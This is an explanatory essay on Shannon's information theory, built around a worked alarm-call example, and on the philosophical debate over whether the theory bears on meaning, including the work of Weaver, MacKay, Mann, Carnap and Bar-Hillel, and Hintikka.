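# Shannon's information theory and the philosophy of meaning, knowledge and mind

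## What does Shannon's theory measure?

Claude Shannon (1948) set out his theory in *A Mathematical Theory of Communication*. The paper gave engineers a single unit for measuring how much information a source produces and how much a telegraph line or a radio link can carry.

Philosophers soon took an interest in the theory because information seems closely related to meaning, knowledge and mental representation, which they had long found hard to explain. An alarm call means something. A person who reads a thermometer comes to know the temperature. A brain state represents the cup on the table, and it can represent a cup even when there is none. If all three are based on information, a theory with exact definitions and proved theorems might explain them. Whether it can, and what else is needed where it cannot, depends on what its quantities measure.

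### Sources, codes and channels

Shannon's model of communication starts with a source, which is anything that produces one of several possible outcomes, each with a probability. In telegraphy, the source is a person picking letters. A transmitter turns the outcome into a signal using a code, a rule that pairs outcomes with signals. In Morse code, for example, the letter E becomes a single dot. The signal travels along a channel, such as a wire or the air, where noise may alter it. A receiver then applies the code in reverse and passes the result to the destination.

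The outcomes at the source can be anything, not only symbols, as long as each has a probability. Mann (2023), in *The relevance of communication theory for theories of representation*, mentions dance steps and restaurant locations as examples.

The important point for Shannon was that the actual message is selected from a set of possible messages, and that a communication system must work for any of them. Many messages also have a meaning, which he set aside as irrelevant to the engineering problem. Warren Weaver, a science administrator who wrote the introductory essay in Shannon and Weaver (1949), *The Mathematical Theory of Communication*, gave an extreme example. A sender can choose between only two messages, the whole text of the King James Bible and the word "Yes". If the sender is equally free to choose either, one on-or-off pulse can indicate the choice to the receiver, so the choice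 amounts to one unit of information, however long the Bible is. Weaver concluded that information in this sense relates more to what one could say than to what one does say.

### Surprisal and entropy

The unit is the bit, short for binary digit, which is the amount of information in a choice between two equally likely outcomes. With n equally likely outcomes, the amount is log₂ n, the power to which one must raise 2 to get n. In *An Overview of the Mathematical Theory of Communication*, D'Alfonso calculates 1 bit for the toss of a fair coin, 2.58 bits for the roll of a die and 3 bits for a raffle among eight people. The logarithm lets the amounts from independent choices be added. Two coin tosses have four equally likely joint outcomes, so together they give log₂ 4, or 2 bits.

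Most sources have outcomes of unequal probability, and someone who learns that a rare outcome has occurred learns more than someone who hears of a common one. The surprisal of an outcome x expresses this:

surprisal of x = log₂ (1 / p(x))

Take a clearing in a forest where, at any given moment, a predator is present with probability 0.25. The presence of a predator has a surprisal of log₂ 4, or 2 bits. Its absence, with probability 0.75, has a surprisal of only 0.415 bits. Shannon himself used no measure for single outcomes, as Weststeijn (2022) notes in *The Relation Between Shannon Information and Semantic Information*, but the measure follows directly from the one he did use, which is an average. He called it the entropy of the source, after a formula of the same shape in statistical physics:

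H(X) = Σ p(x) log₂ (1 / p(x))

The sign Σ means that the terms for all the outcomes are added. For the clearing, the sum is 0.25 × 2 + 0.75 × 0.415, or 0.811 bits. A source with two outcomes has its highest entropy, 1 bit, when both are equally likely. The entropy is zero when one outcome is certain, so a machine that can only print the digits of π has zero entropy.

Shannon set three conditions for a measure of uncertainty and proved that only the entropy formula meets them all, apart from the choice of unit. First, the measure should change smoothly as the probabilities change. Second, among equally likely outcomes, it should grow with their number. Third, if someone makes a choice in two stages, the total uncertainty should equal that of the first stage plus that of the second, weighted by how often the second stage occurs. For example, a choice among three outcomes with probabilities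 1/2, 1/3 and 1/6 must have the same uncertainty as a fair coin toss followed, half of the time, by a choice with odds of two to one. Both come to 1.459 bits. Shannon wrote, however, that the real justification of the definition would lie in its implications, by which he meant his theorems about coding.

The source coding theorem is the simpler of the theory's two main theorems. According to it, a code that lets the receiver recover every outcome must use, on average, at least as many binary digits per outcome as the entropy of the source, and some code comes as close to that limit as one likes. Shannon's example is a source that produces the letters A, B, C and D with probabilities 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and 1/8. A code with signals of equal length uses two digits per letter. Giving the more common letters shorter signals, with 0 for A, 10 for B, 110 for C and 111 for D, reduces the average to 1.75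 digits, which is exactly the entropy.

A single report of "predator" or "no predator" in the clearing needs at least one digit, but an observer can use fewer digits on average by reporting in batches. Suppose that successive observations are independent and that the observer reports them in pairs, with one digit for the most common pair (no predator both times), two digits for one of the mixed pairs and three digits for each of the remaining pairs. The average is then 0.844 digits per observation. Longer batches lower the average further towards 0.811, but the observer has to wait longer for each batch to fill up.

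Entropy therefore has two natural readings, as a degree of uncertainty about what the source will produce and as a limit on how far one can compress a record of what it produced. The philosopher of physics Christopher Timpson accepts only the compression reading. As Weststeijn reports, part of Timpson's case is that other formulas also measure uncertainty if one gives up Shannon's condition about stages, so entropy is unique only as a measure of compression. Weststeijn answers that a single quantity can have both uses. That seems right, at least for the purposes here, because what makes a series of outcomes hard to guess also makes it hard to compress.

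### The alarm call

The signal is an alarm call, which an animal at the edge of the clearing gives with probability 0.9 if a predator is present and 0.1 if none is. Multiplication gives the probabilities of the four possible combinations.

| | Call | Silence | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Predator | 0.225 | 0.025 | 0.25 |
| No predator | 0.075 | 0.675 | 0.75 |
| Total | 0.3 | 0.7 | 1 |

A listener can work out the chance of a predator from the left-hand column. Calls occur in 30% of cases, and a call and a predator occur together in 22.5% of cases, so the probability of a predator given a call is 0.225 / 0.3, or 0.75. Given silence, it is 0.025 / 0.7, or about 0.036.

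Counting errors does not measure how much information the animal's behaviour carries about the predator. Shannon rejected this method using an example in which a source sends 1,000 binary digits per second, zeros and ones equally often, and noise flips one in a hundred. Subtracting the ten wrong digits gives 990 bits per second, but the true rate is lower because the receiver does not know which ten are wrong. If the noise were so heavy that the received digits were unrelated to those sent, half would still match by chance, and subtracting the errors would give a rate of 500 bits per second even though the line carried no information.

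The right thing to subtract is the uncertainty that the receiver still has about the source, on average, after getting the signal. Shannon called this the equivocation:

H(X|Y) = Σ p(y) × (entropy of X given y)

Here X is the source, Y is the signal, and the sum runs over all the signals. For Shannon's noisy line the equivocation is 81 bits per second, which leaves a true rate of 919. Shannon also interpreted the equivocation as the rate at which an onlooker who could see both the input and the output would have to supply information for the receiver to correct practically all the mistakes.

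For the alarm call the equivocation is 0.3 × 0.811 + 0.7 × 0.222, or 0.399 bits. Subtracting it from the entropy of the source gives what later writers call the mutual information (Shannon had no separate name for it, and used it as the rate of transmission):

I(X;Y) = H(X) − H(X|Y) = 0.811 − 0.399 = 0.412 bits

The entropy given a call is 0.811 bits, the same as before the animal did anything. The call changes the odds from three to one against a predator to three to one in favour, so the listener is just as uncertain as before, though it now thinks a predator is more likely than not. All of the reduction in uncertainty comes from the silences, which make the listener nearly certain that the clearing is safe. Yet the call sends the other animals up the trees. Mutual information is an average over everything the signaller might do, so it does not show how much a particular signal matters,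 or even whether that signal made anyone more certain.

The quantity is also symmetric. One can start from the animal instead of the predator. The entropy of its behaviour, with calls 30% of the time, is 0.881 bits. Someone who knows whether a predator is present is still unsure whether the animal will call, and that remaining uncertainty is 0.469 bits. The difference is again 0.412. The predator's presence therefore provides as much information about the call as the call provides about the predator. A third way of writing the same number shows why this must always be so:

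I(X;Y) = Σ p(x,y) log₂ ( p(x,y) / (p(x) p(y)) )

Each term in the formula compares the probability of a combination of signal and source values with what it would be if signal and source were independent. The formula does not specify which variable is the signal and which is the source.

A channel can lose information even when nothing in it is random. D'Alfonso retells a case from the philosopher Fred Dretske, in which eight employees choose one of themselves at random and send the boss a note with the name. The choice produces 3 bits of information. But the employees have agreed to write "Herman" whether Herman or Barbara is chosen. The choice fully determines the note, yet a boss who reads "Herman" cannot tell which of the two was chosen. This leaves 1 bit of uncertainty in a quarter of the cases, so the equivocation is 0.25 bits and 2.75 bits get through. Subtracting the noise, which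 is zero, from the notes' entropy of 2.75 bits again gives the same result.

### How much a noisy channel can carry

The 0.412 bits depend on how often predators come as well as on how reliable the animal is. To get a figure for the channel alone, Shannon took the largest mutual information that any source could achieve over it, and called this the channel's capacity:

C = max I(X;Y), over all possible probabilities for the source

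The alarm call is a binary symmetric channel, which has two inputs and the same probability of error for both (see, for example, MacKay, *Information Theory, Inference, and Learning Algorithms*). With an error probability of 0.1, its capacity is 0.531 bits per use. The alarm call conveys less than this on average, because a source reaches capacity only if its two outcomes are equally likely, and predators are rarely in the clearing.

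Capacity is important because of the noisy-channel theorem. Shannon proved that as long as the source produces no more bits per second than the capacity, there is a code that makes errors as rare as one likes without slowing the source down. This is surprising because one would expect greater reliability over a noisy channel always to require sending more slowly, with so much repetition needed to remove nearly all errors that almost nothing gets sent. If the source's rate exceeds the capacity, there is no such code, and the equivocation is always at least as large as the excess.

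In his proof, Shannon considers all the ways of assigning messages to long signals at random and shows that the average error over all these codes is tiny, so at least one of them must be good. He admitted that the proof gives no practical way to find one, but he did describe a code for a special case, devised by Richard Hamming. Suppose that in each block of seven digits, either nothing goes wrong or exactly one digit flips, and that all eight possibilities are equally likely. It takes 3 bits to tell eight possibilities apart, which leaves 4 of the 7 for the message. Hamming's code uses four digits for the message and sets the other three so that each of three overlapping groups of four digits contains an even number of ones. The receiver checks the three groups, and the pattern of passes and failures gives the position of any wrong digit.

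To apply the theorem to the animal, suppose it sees perfectly, so that all the mistakes arise between its decision to call and the sound. If it has one chance to call per observation, the source produces 0.811 bits per observation and the channel can carry at most 0.531, so no code can bring the equivocation below 0.280 bits. (The plain code leaves 0.399.) With two chances per observation, the capacity rises to 1.062 bits, which is enough for codes with almost no errors. But these codes work only on long runs of observations, and an alarm delayed until the animal has collected them is of little use to its neighbours. Capacity is defined without regard to when the information arrives or what it is for.

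### The same number with the code reversed

Next, suppose the animal swaps its code, calling with probability 0.9 when there is no predator and 0.1 when there is one. The columns for call and silence in the table change places. Calls now happen 70% of the time, and the probability of a predator given a call falls from 0.75 to 0.036.

The mutual information is still 0.412 bits, because the four combined probabilities are the same numbers under new headings, and the sum does not depend on the headings. Shannon showed that, in general, replacing the signals one for one with others leaves the rate of transmission unchanged. This is welcome to engineers, since it makes no difference to a telegraph company whether a dot stands for E or T, provided that both ends use the same code and the lengths of the signals still suit the frequencies of the letters.

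This is a difficulty for anyone who hopes to get meaning out of the theory. A call that was a sign of danger under the old code is a sign of safety under the new one. An animal that kept to its old habits would run when there was no predator and feed when there was one. The call carries the same amount of information about predators under both codes, 0.412 bits, but its content, meaning what it indicates to be so, is reversed. The amount of information therefore does not determine the content, and someone who knows only the amount cannot tell whether to run when they hear the call.

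The probabilities behind the amount differ between the two codes, and a theory of content might use them. A listener who knows the whole table, including the headings, knows which outcome to bet on. A theory could also use the code itself. Mann argues that in communication engineering the code determines what each signal stands for, and that no measure of correlation does. If heads is coded as 1 and tails as 0, the signal 101 stands for heads, tails, heads. If the code is reversed, it stands for tails, heads, tails. An engineer can look up the code, but nobody wrote one down for the animal, so one would have to say what makes a given rule the animal's code.

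### Second-hand alarms

One more theorem, the data-processing inequality, concerns signals that pass through several hands. Let X be the source, Y a signal from it, and Z something that depends on X only by way of Y. Then

I(X;Z) ≤ I(X;Y)

No change to a signal after it leaves the source can increase the information it carries about the source. Shannon proved a version of this in an appendix, for any operation on the received signal, including random ones. Venkataramanan (2015), in *Data Processing, Fano's Inequality, Channel Coding Converse*, gives the case where the output of one channel feeds into a second.

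A second animal that cannot see the clearing and copies its neighbour is in that situation. Suppose it calls after a call and stays silent after silence 90% of the time, and does the opposite the other 10%. If a predator is present, the second animal calls when both animals are right or both are wrong, which has a probability of 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1, or 0.82. If no predator is present, it calls with probability 0.18. The mutual information between the predator and the second animal's behaviour is then about 0.245 bits, down from 0.412, and the probability of a predator given the second animal's call is about 0.60. A third animal that copied the second equally well would reduce the mutual information to about 0.15 bits.

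Some steps lose no information. An animal that copied the first one perfectly would keep all 0.412 bits, and so would one that always did the reverse, since that only swaps the code again. Xie, in a course on information theory at Duke University, states that a step loses nothing exactly when the earlier signal provides no further information about the source once one knows the last signal. The inequality does not apply if the second animal also glances at the clearing itself. It may well then carry more information about the predator than its neighbour does, because some of that information did not come through the neighbour.

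Processing can be useful even when it adds no information about the original message. For example, the receiver at the end of a telegraph line turns dots and dashes back into letters, which the reader can use. Ease of use is therefore another thing that bits do not measure.

### What has to stay fixed

To calculate any of these figures, someone must first supply a list of possible outcomes and a probability for each. Shannon took both as given, and his theory is neutral on whether the probabilities are facts about the world or reflect the beliefs of the person describing it.

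The list matters because entropy depends on how finely the list divides the possibilities. Suppose half of the predators are hawks and half are snakes. If the list distinguishes them, the entropy of the source rises from 0.811 to 1.061 bits. The animal has only one call for both, so the mutual information stays at 0.412 bits and the equivocation rises by 0.25 bits. Nothing in the mathematics makes either list the correct one.

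The probabilities have to be stable. Except where he stated otherwise, Shannon assumed that a source is ergodic, which means roughly that any long stretch of its output has the same statistics as any other. In his essay in Shannon and Weaver, Weaver compares such a source to a poll-taker's dream, because every reasonably large sample is representative. Outcomes can depend on earlier ones, as long as the pattern of dependence stays the same. English text can count as ergodic, for example, even though a Q makes a U very likely. Shannon contrasted an ergodic source with a mixed one, where chance picks one of several statistical patterns at the start and the output then keeps to it, so no single stretch of output, however long, shows the statistics of the mixture.

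Probabilities in nature are often less stable than those in a telegraph office. Suppose predators visit the clearing with probability 0.45 in summer and 0.05 in winter, which still averages 0.25 over a year with seasons of equal length, and the animal is exactly as reliable as before. Its behaviour then carries 0.526 bits about predators in summer and 0.115 bits in winter. A biologist who recorded the calls for a whole year and ignored the seasons would report 0.412 bits, which is not the correct figure for either season.

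## Did Shannon say that meaning is irrelevant?

As the swapped alarm code showed, the amount of information in a signal does not determine what the signal means. Many philosophers have gone further and held that Shannon's theory as a whole has no bearing on meaning. They often cite a remark by Shannon himself in the second paragraph of his 1948 paper. Shannon noted that messages frequently have meaning, in that they refer to things or are correlated with them, and then wrote that "these semantic aspects of communication are irrelevant to the engineering problem."

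The engineering problem is to reproduce at one place a message selected at another. For this, the designer of a telegraph system needs to know only how common each message is, in order to give the common ones short signals. Shannon mentions the standard greeting telegrams of his time, which were sent as short sequences of numbers. People sent these greetings often because of what they meant, but a designer would have given an equally short signal to a meaningless phrase that people sent just as often.

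### Weaver's three levels

Weaver thought the theory could do more. In Shannon and Weaver, he divided the problems of communication into three levels. The technical problem, Level A, is how accurately a system can transmit symbols. The semantic problem, Level B, is how precisely the symbols convey the meaning the sender intended. The effectiveness problem, Level C, is how well the meaning, once received, leads the receiver to act as the sender wants. To show why Level B is hard, Weaver imagined a Mr. Y who suspects that Mr. X has not followed him and asks whether he understands. Mr. X answers "Certainly, I do", but he may not have understood the question either, even if every word arrived perfectly.

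Weaver granted that Shannon's theory applies in the first instance only to Level A, but claimed that it was also, to a significant degree, a theory of the other two levels. One of his reasons was that the upper levels can use only as much accuracy as Level A makes possible. He was right about this, and the data-processing inequality makes the point exact. Interpretation comes after the signal, so it cannot restore information about the source that the signal has lost. But this limits how many messages a receiver can tell apart, not how much each one means, and in Weaver's own example a single pulse stands for the whole Bible.

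His other reasons were analogies. He proposed adding a "semantic receiver" to Shannon's diagram, which would decode the message a second time to suit the audience, and a source of "semantic noise", for distortions of meaning that the sender did not intend. He also suggested that an audience has a capacity, as a channel does, and that a speaker who exceeds it causes general confusion and does not merely lose the excess. Weaver did not define any of these quantities, so there was nothing to prove about them. He wrote that Shannon's analysis had cleared the air, so that one was now, perhaps for the first time, "ready for a real theory of meaning". He did not say that he had one. (Engineers came back to the upper levels much later, among them Bao, Basu and colleagues (2011), in *Towards a Theory of Semantic Communication*.)

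### Shannon's warning and MacKay's proposal

By the mid-1950s the theory was spreading so fast that engineers were debating whether their professional group should also cover biology, psychology, linguistics and management. Shannon (1956) tried to temper the enthusiasm in a short note, *The Bandwagon*, writing that information theory had "perhaps been ballooned to an importance beyond its actual accomplishments". He thought the theory was not necessarily relevant to psychology, economics and other social sciences, and called it "sold, if not oversold", as Noll also records in *Claude E. Shannon*.

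That is a warning against applying the theory carelessly, not a claim that it could never help with meaning. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Semantic Conceptions of Information* quotes another passage in which Shannon expected several concepts of information to prove useful and doubted that any one would serve every application.

Donald MacKay, a physicist who worked on the brain (not the David MacKay who wrote the textbook on coding), wanted the theory of information to include meaning. His papers from the 1950s and 1960s appear in MacKay (1969), *Information, Mechanism and Meaning*. He complained that engineers had measured only one feature of messages, their unexpectedness, and that people had confused this measure with information itself.

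MacKay's own definition of meaning, which Adams quotes in *The Informational Turn in Philosophy*, starts from the receiver. At any moment, an organism with goals is ready to do certain things if certain circumstances arise. A feeding animal may be ready to move on if the food runs out and to climb if it sees a hawk. A message changes what the animal is ready to do, and its meaning is the selection it makes from all the possible states of readiness. An alarm call can therefore have a meaning even if the animal that hears it stays where it is, because the animal may now be ready to run at the first rustle. Under this definition, swapping the code changes a call's meaning, although the number of bits stays the same. Once the listeners have learned the new code, the same sound makes them ready to go on feeding. Meaning is thus a relation between a message and a particular recipient, so a call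 can mean one thing to a neighbour and another to a hawk that overhears it.

Adams objects that MacKay's "meaning" cannot be false. A false alarm changes what listeners are ready to do just as a true one does, and nothing in MacKay's definition makes it a mistake. MacKay's receivers have goals, but we can't define a false alarm as one that produces readiness that doesn't serve those goals, because a true alarm can do the same. An animal that climbs a tree to escape a real hawk may meet a snake there. To call an alarm false, we need to know which state of the world it is about, and Adams finds no good account of this in MacKay's work.

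### From one remark to a general doctrine

According to MacKay, by 1955 people commonly said that information theory has nothing to do with meaning. He called this a "hardening dogma", in a passage Mann quotes in the undated manuscript *Consequences of a functional account of information*. Mann's 2023 paper traces the later history of this view among philosophers.

Yehoshua Bar-Hillel and Rudolf Carnap, who were about to offer their own theory of the information in sentences, wrote in 1953 that Shannon's measures concern only how frequently symbols occur, not what they symbolise. They did not say whether they meant the symbols a customer hands in or those sent down the wire. Dretske, who in 1981 cited them as the best-known sceptics, wrote explicitly of signals. He held that the theory describes how much information a signal carries and leaves aside what specific information it carries. In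 1983 Daniel Dennett called the theory "mute" about the contents of the channels and vehicles whose capacity it measures. In 2017 he compared it to a way of measuring volumes of liquid that ignores whether the liquid is paint, wine or milk.

Mann notes that Weaver misquoted Shannon. Shannon wrote "these semantic aspects", which refers back to the meanings of messages. Weaver quoted him as writing "the semantic aspects", and Dretske repeated the error. The misquotation isn't misleading in Weaver's essay, because the surrounding sentences are plainly about messages, but on its own it seems to cover the meaning of anything in the system, including the signals.

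The misquotation is only part of the explanation, because Bar-Hillel also had an argument that did not rely on Shannon's authority. According to Adams, he pointed out in 1955 that sending a statement and the event it describes are generally different events with different probabilities. For example, people rarely send a telegram saying that the sun has risen, although sunrise is almost certain. A measure based on how often people send that telegram therefore does not show how much anyone learns from it about the sun.

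### Messages and signals

Mann argues against the claim that Shannon's theory places no constraints on a philosophical theory of representation. He accepts Shannon's remark as a remark about messages. Once a designer knows the probabilities of the messages, their meanings make no further difference to the choice of code. But Mann argues that the signals must still have content. In Morse code, for example, the dot stands for the letter E even if the letter itself means nothing.

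Shannon wrote that dots and dashes "represent" letters, and textbooks on the theory use the same word, along with "describe" and "specify". Mann cites this vocabulary as evidence but allows that it could be reinterpreted. His stronger evidence comes from the theorems. The source coding theorem gives the smallest average number of binary digits needed to encode a given source. A telegraph operator who sent a single 0 at the end of each day, whatever the customers had written, would use far fewer digits than the entropy requires. This is consistent with the theorem because the 0 does not record what the customers wrote. The theorem is about digits that specify a message, so Mann concludes that it makes sense only if signals stand for messages.

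A second argument for the doctrine starts from mutual information, which astronomers have used to measure how closely the shapes of galaxies are correlated with their surroundings. Nobody supposes that a galaxy's shape is a message about its neighbourhood. Behavioural ecologists distinguish "signals", which have the function of informing a receiver, from "cues", which are anything else a receiver finds informative. The honeybee's waggle dance is a signal because it evolved to direct other bees to food, while the position of the sun, which bees also use to navigate, is a cue. Mutual information is defined for both and cannot be used to distinguish them.

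Mann agrees, but denies that the same is true of the rest of the theory. The noisy-channel theorem concerns how reliable communication can become if the sender chooses a good code. Rate-distortion theory, which finds the fewest bits needed to keep errors below a chosen level, also assumes that a sender can adjust the code, but nobody can adjust a cue such as the sun. By contrast, John Kelly proved in 1956 that a fixed amount of mutual information limits how much a receiver can gain by using it, and his theorem applies to both cues and signals. Because some of the theory's results apply only to signals, Mann infers that the theory does distinguish signals from cues.

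Whether it does depends on what "distinguish" means. Suppose that the grass in the clearing rustles with probability 0.9 when a predator is present and 0.1 when none is. The table of probabilities is then the same as for the alarm call, and so is every quantity calculated from it, including the capacity. We can tell that the noisy-channel theorem is of practical use for the call and not for the grass only if we already know that the animal's calling can be adapted to its listeners' needs and the rustling cannot. Shannon's model includes a sender and a receiver, but whoever applies it has to decide what counts as each.

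Dennett's comparison with liquids raises the same issue. Mann concedes that one can measure a channel's capacity without knowing what anyone uses the channel for. For example, an army that could control precisely enough where bees find food could send its orders by waggle dance. But once the army has fixed a list of orders and a code, each dance stands for a particular order, and Mann says the theory then specifies what the liquid is as well as measuring its volume. This seems to credit the theory with too much, since the army decided what the dances would stand for and the theory takes that decision as given. Still, Mann needs less than this to refute the claim he is attacking. If engineers are right to treat a dot as standing for E, that constrains a philosophical theory of representation, which has to allow for it or explain it away.

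### Is encoding only a shuffling of symbols?

An encoder turns symbols of one kind into symbols of another. A sceptic could object that this is not enough to give the new symbols content. If a machine replaced every letter in a book with a number, for no purpose, that would not make the numbers *about* letters. Mann agrees, but replies that encoding in Shannon's theory involves more than replacement, because the sender and the receiver have a joint task. Engineers build the encoder to produce something the decoder can use, and build the decoder to use it, so that the receiver recovers the original message.

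On Mann's view, a signal's content explains the decoder's success, not its behaviour. The voltage on the wire is enough to explain why the decoder prints an E. But to explain why it succeeds in printing the letter the customer wrote, we have to mention the relation between the signal and that letter.

The reply works, but it changes where the content comes from. The pointless machine and a telegraph encoder could have identical circuits and statistics, and only the encoder's output would stand for anything, because the two systems differ in purpose. Mann takes his account of purposes from teleosemantics, the family of theories on which content depends on function. He does not take it from Shannon, who could leave the purpose to the engineers.

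### Letters and what they mean

The content that Mann establishes for telegraph signals is also thin. Suppose someone telegraphs the word FIRE. The dots and dashes stand for the letters F, I, R and E in that order, whether the sender is reporting a blaze, ordering soldiers to shoot, or typing at random. If noise turns the word into FIVE, the system has made an error that the theory can count. But the system has made no error if FIRE arrives intact when there is no fire, even though the telegram may be false.

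Mann draws this distinction in the undated manuscript, where he says that an encoded message usually carries two meanings, one inside the other. The outer meaning is which string of symbols to reconstruct. The inner meaning is whatever that string means, if it means anything, and Mann agrees that the mathematics does not capture it. But the inner meaning is what most people have in mind when they ask what a telegram means, and Bar-Hillel's argument about the sunrise fully applies to it. The philosophers who said that the theory leaves out meaning were right about the words in the telegram, even if they were wrong to say the same of the dots and dashes.

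Some signals have only one layer of meaning. In the clearing, the source is the presence or absence of a predator. If the alarm call stands for an outcome at its source, it stands for a predator, with no string of letters in between. Bar-Hillel's gap between the statement and the event also disappears, because the probabilities in the table are those of the predator being there or not. Mann's argument is therefore most promising for simple signals like this one. But it also depends most on something outside Shannon's theory here, because no engineer gave the animal and its listeners a joint task, and Mann has to rely on natural selection instead.

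## Can the information in a sentence be calculated from its logical probability?

Shannon's measures use the probability that someone will send a sentence. Bar-Hillel's example of the sunrise telegram suggests using the probability that the sentence is true instead. Carnap and Bar-Hillel (1952), in *An Outline of a Theory of Semantic Information*, developed a theory of this kind for declarative sentences, based on the idea that a sentence is more informative the more possibilities it excludes. "It will be wet and windy tomorrow" excludes more kinds of weather than "It will be wet tomorrow", and "It will be wet or it won't" excludes none. Karl Popper had already applied this idea to scientific theories in 1934, as D'Agostino (2013) points out in *Semantic Information and the Trivialization of Logic*. Popper held that a theory is more informative about the world the more observations it forbids.

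### Possibilities and their weights

To count possibilities, Carnap and Bar-Hillel started from a simple language. It has names for a fixed number of individuals, words for a fixed number of basic properties, and connecting words such as "not", "and" and "or". A state-description is a sentence that specifies, for every individual and every basic property, whether the individual has the property. In their main example, a census of three people, a, b and c, records only whether each is male or female and whether each is young or old. These six yes-or-no facts give 2⁶, or 64, state-descriptions. The sentence "a is male and young, and b is female and young" leaves both facts about c open, so it is true in four of the 64. Carnap and Bar-Hillel identified its content with the state-descriptions it excludes, which are the other 60. The content of one sentence then includes the content of another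 exactly when the first logically implies the second.

To get an amount, they gave each state-description a positive weight, with all the weights adding up to 1. The logical probability of a sentence, p(s), is the total weight of the state-descriptions in which it is true. A sentence has this probability before any evidence comes in, so it need not match how often people utter the sentence or how often the event occurs. Carnap and Bar-Hillel then defined two measures:

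cont(s) = 1 − p(s)

inf(s) = log₂ (1 / p(s)) = −log₂ p(s)

The first measure is the total weight of the possibilities that the sentence excludes. The second has the same form as surprisal but uses logical probability instead of frequency.

Suppose a language covers just three independent facts about the clearing: whether there is a hawk, whether there is a snake and whether it is raining. This gives eight cases, which we can take to be equally likely.

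| Sentence | Cases excluded | p | cont | inf (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hawk and snake | 6 | 0.25 | 0.75 | 2 |
| Hawk | 4 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 |
| Hawk or snake | 2 | 0.75 | 0.25 | 0.415 |
| Hawk or no hawk | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Hawk and no hawk | 8 | 0 | 1 | infinite |

Carnap and Bar-Hillel kept both measures because each fits an intuition that the other violates. Suppose someone learns that there is a hawk, and then that there is a snake. By the cont measure, the first sentence gives 0.5 but the second adds only 0.25, because both sentences exclude the two cases with neither animal and cont counts those cases only once. But the two facts are independent, so one would expect the second sentence to be as informative after the first as before it. The inf measure fits this expectation, giving 1 bit for each sentence.

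One would also expect two sentences together to carry no more information than the sum of what they carry separately, but inf can violate this expectation. "There is a hawk" carries 1 bit. "There is a hawk exactly if there is a snake and it is raining" also carries 1 bit, because it is true in four of the eight cases. Only one case makes both sentences true, so together they carry 3 bits. By cont, the pair comes to 0.875, which is less than the sum of 0.5 and 0.5. Carnap and Bar-Hillel concluded that the everyday idea of an amount of information combines at least two ideas.

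The results also depend on the choice of weights, which the language alone does not settle. Equal weights make the calculations easy, but Carnap and Bar-Hillel pointed out that nobody who used them could learn from experience. However many people in a census turned out to be male, the probability that the next one was male would still be 1/2. For scientific purposes they preferred weights that favour uniform populations. With the weights they studied most closely, the probability that the third person is male rises to 2/3 if the first two are, and the sentence saying that the third is male then carries 0.585 bits instead of 1.

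Once someone has chosen the weights, averages of inf behave like Shannon's quantities. Carnap and Bar-Hillel imagined a man, Jones, who is bright, average or dull with probabilities of 1/4, 1/2 and 1/4. Learning which he is would provide 1.5 bits on average. An intelligence test whose results are only loosely related to his intelligence provides 0.25 bits on average. The remaining 1.25 bits correspond to Shannon's equivocation, and the 0.25 bits to mutual information.

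### Contradictions

According to the last row of the table, "There is a hawk and there is no hawk" carries an infinite amount of information. The infinity arises when a series of messages excludes the eight cases one at a time. The first message adds only 0.19 bits. Later ones add more, and the seventh, which decides between the last two cases, adds 1 bit. The listener now has 3 bits and knows everything the language can express. An eighth message would exclude the one remaining case. Its probability given the other seven is zero, so its inf value is infinite.

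Carnap and Bar-Hillel accepted this result. They replied that information in their sense does not have to be true, so a false sentence that says a lot is highly informative. A self-contradictory sentence, they wrote, "asserts too much; it is too informative to be true."

The reply makes sense if cont and inf measure logical strength, because a contradiction logically implies every other sentence. It is less convincing if they are meant to measure what someone can learn from a sentence. Popper argued instead that a contradiction is uninformative because everything follows from it, so it does not single out any statement as the one to believe. He applied his own measure only to consistent theories. Shannon's theory avoids the problem in a similar way, because a source never produces an impossible outcome.

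The simplest fix is therefore to say that only consistent sentences carry information. D'Agostino suggests this, but adds that people often cannot tell whether a large collection of statements is consistent. If the collection contained a hidden contradiction, it would carry no information, and the people who accepted it might never notice.

### Learning by deduction

At the other extreme, logical truths such as "There is a hawk or there is no hawk" carry no information. This seems right for such a trivial sentence, but the conclusion of any valid deduction also adds no information to its premises. Suppose someone knows that there is a hawk or a snake and that there is no hawk, and deduces that there is a snake. The premises together exclude six of the eight cases, including all four that the conclusion excludes, so the conclusion adds nothing. By this measure, a mathematician who proves a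 theorem from axioms learns nothing. The philosopher Jaakko Hintikka called this the "scandal of deduction" in 1973.

Carnap and Bar-Hillel had foreseen this, and noted that on their theory "17 × 19 = 323" carries no information. They explained that one can think of their measures as describing an ideal receiver, who knows all of logic and mathematics and has a perfect memory. They compared this to the physics of ideal gases, which is useful even though no real gas is ideal. They allowed that the multiplication might be very informative to some people in another, psychological sense.

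Carl Hempel made a similar claim in 1945, writing that a theorem can be psychologically new to us although it says nothing objectively new. Hintikka objected that this would turn proof into "some sort of intellectual psychoanalysis". *The Enduring Scandal of Deduction* (D'Agostino and Floridi, 2008) sets out another, more technical argument of his. In first-order logic, which has words for relations and for "every" and "some", no mechanical procedure can determine for every sentence whether it is a logical truth. There would therefore be no general method for calculating how much information a sentence carries, and Hintikka thought a measure with this defect "well-nigh absurd".

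Hintikka therefore distinguished depth information, which is Carnap and Bar-Hillel's quantity, from surface information, which is always calculable. Deduction can increase only surface information, and it does so through steps that introduce new individuals into the argument. For example, suppose that every animal in a group fears some animal in the group. To show that every animal fears one that itself fears some animal in the group, we pick any animal, then one that it fears, and then one that the second animal fears. D'Agostino and Larese (2023), in *A depth-bounded approach to classical first-order logic*, find conceptual and technical difficulties in Hintikka's work, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes his attempt as heroic but unsuccessful.

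The main shortcoming of Hintikka's proposal is that it covers few deductions. Surface information grows only in some arguments that involve relations, such as "fears". It never grows in arguments that use only properties of single individuals, or only words such as "and" and "or". Carnap and Bar-Hillel's language contains only such properties and words, so the proposal makes no difference to the sentences for which they designed their theory.

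Hintikka was content with this because one can test such sentences mechanically, by listing all the cases and checking each one. D'Agostino and Floridi reply that such a procedure may be useless in practice. Sixty yes-or-no facts give more than a billion billion cases, and computer scientists widely believe, though they have not proved, that no method is fast enough for all such problems.

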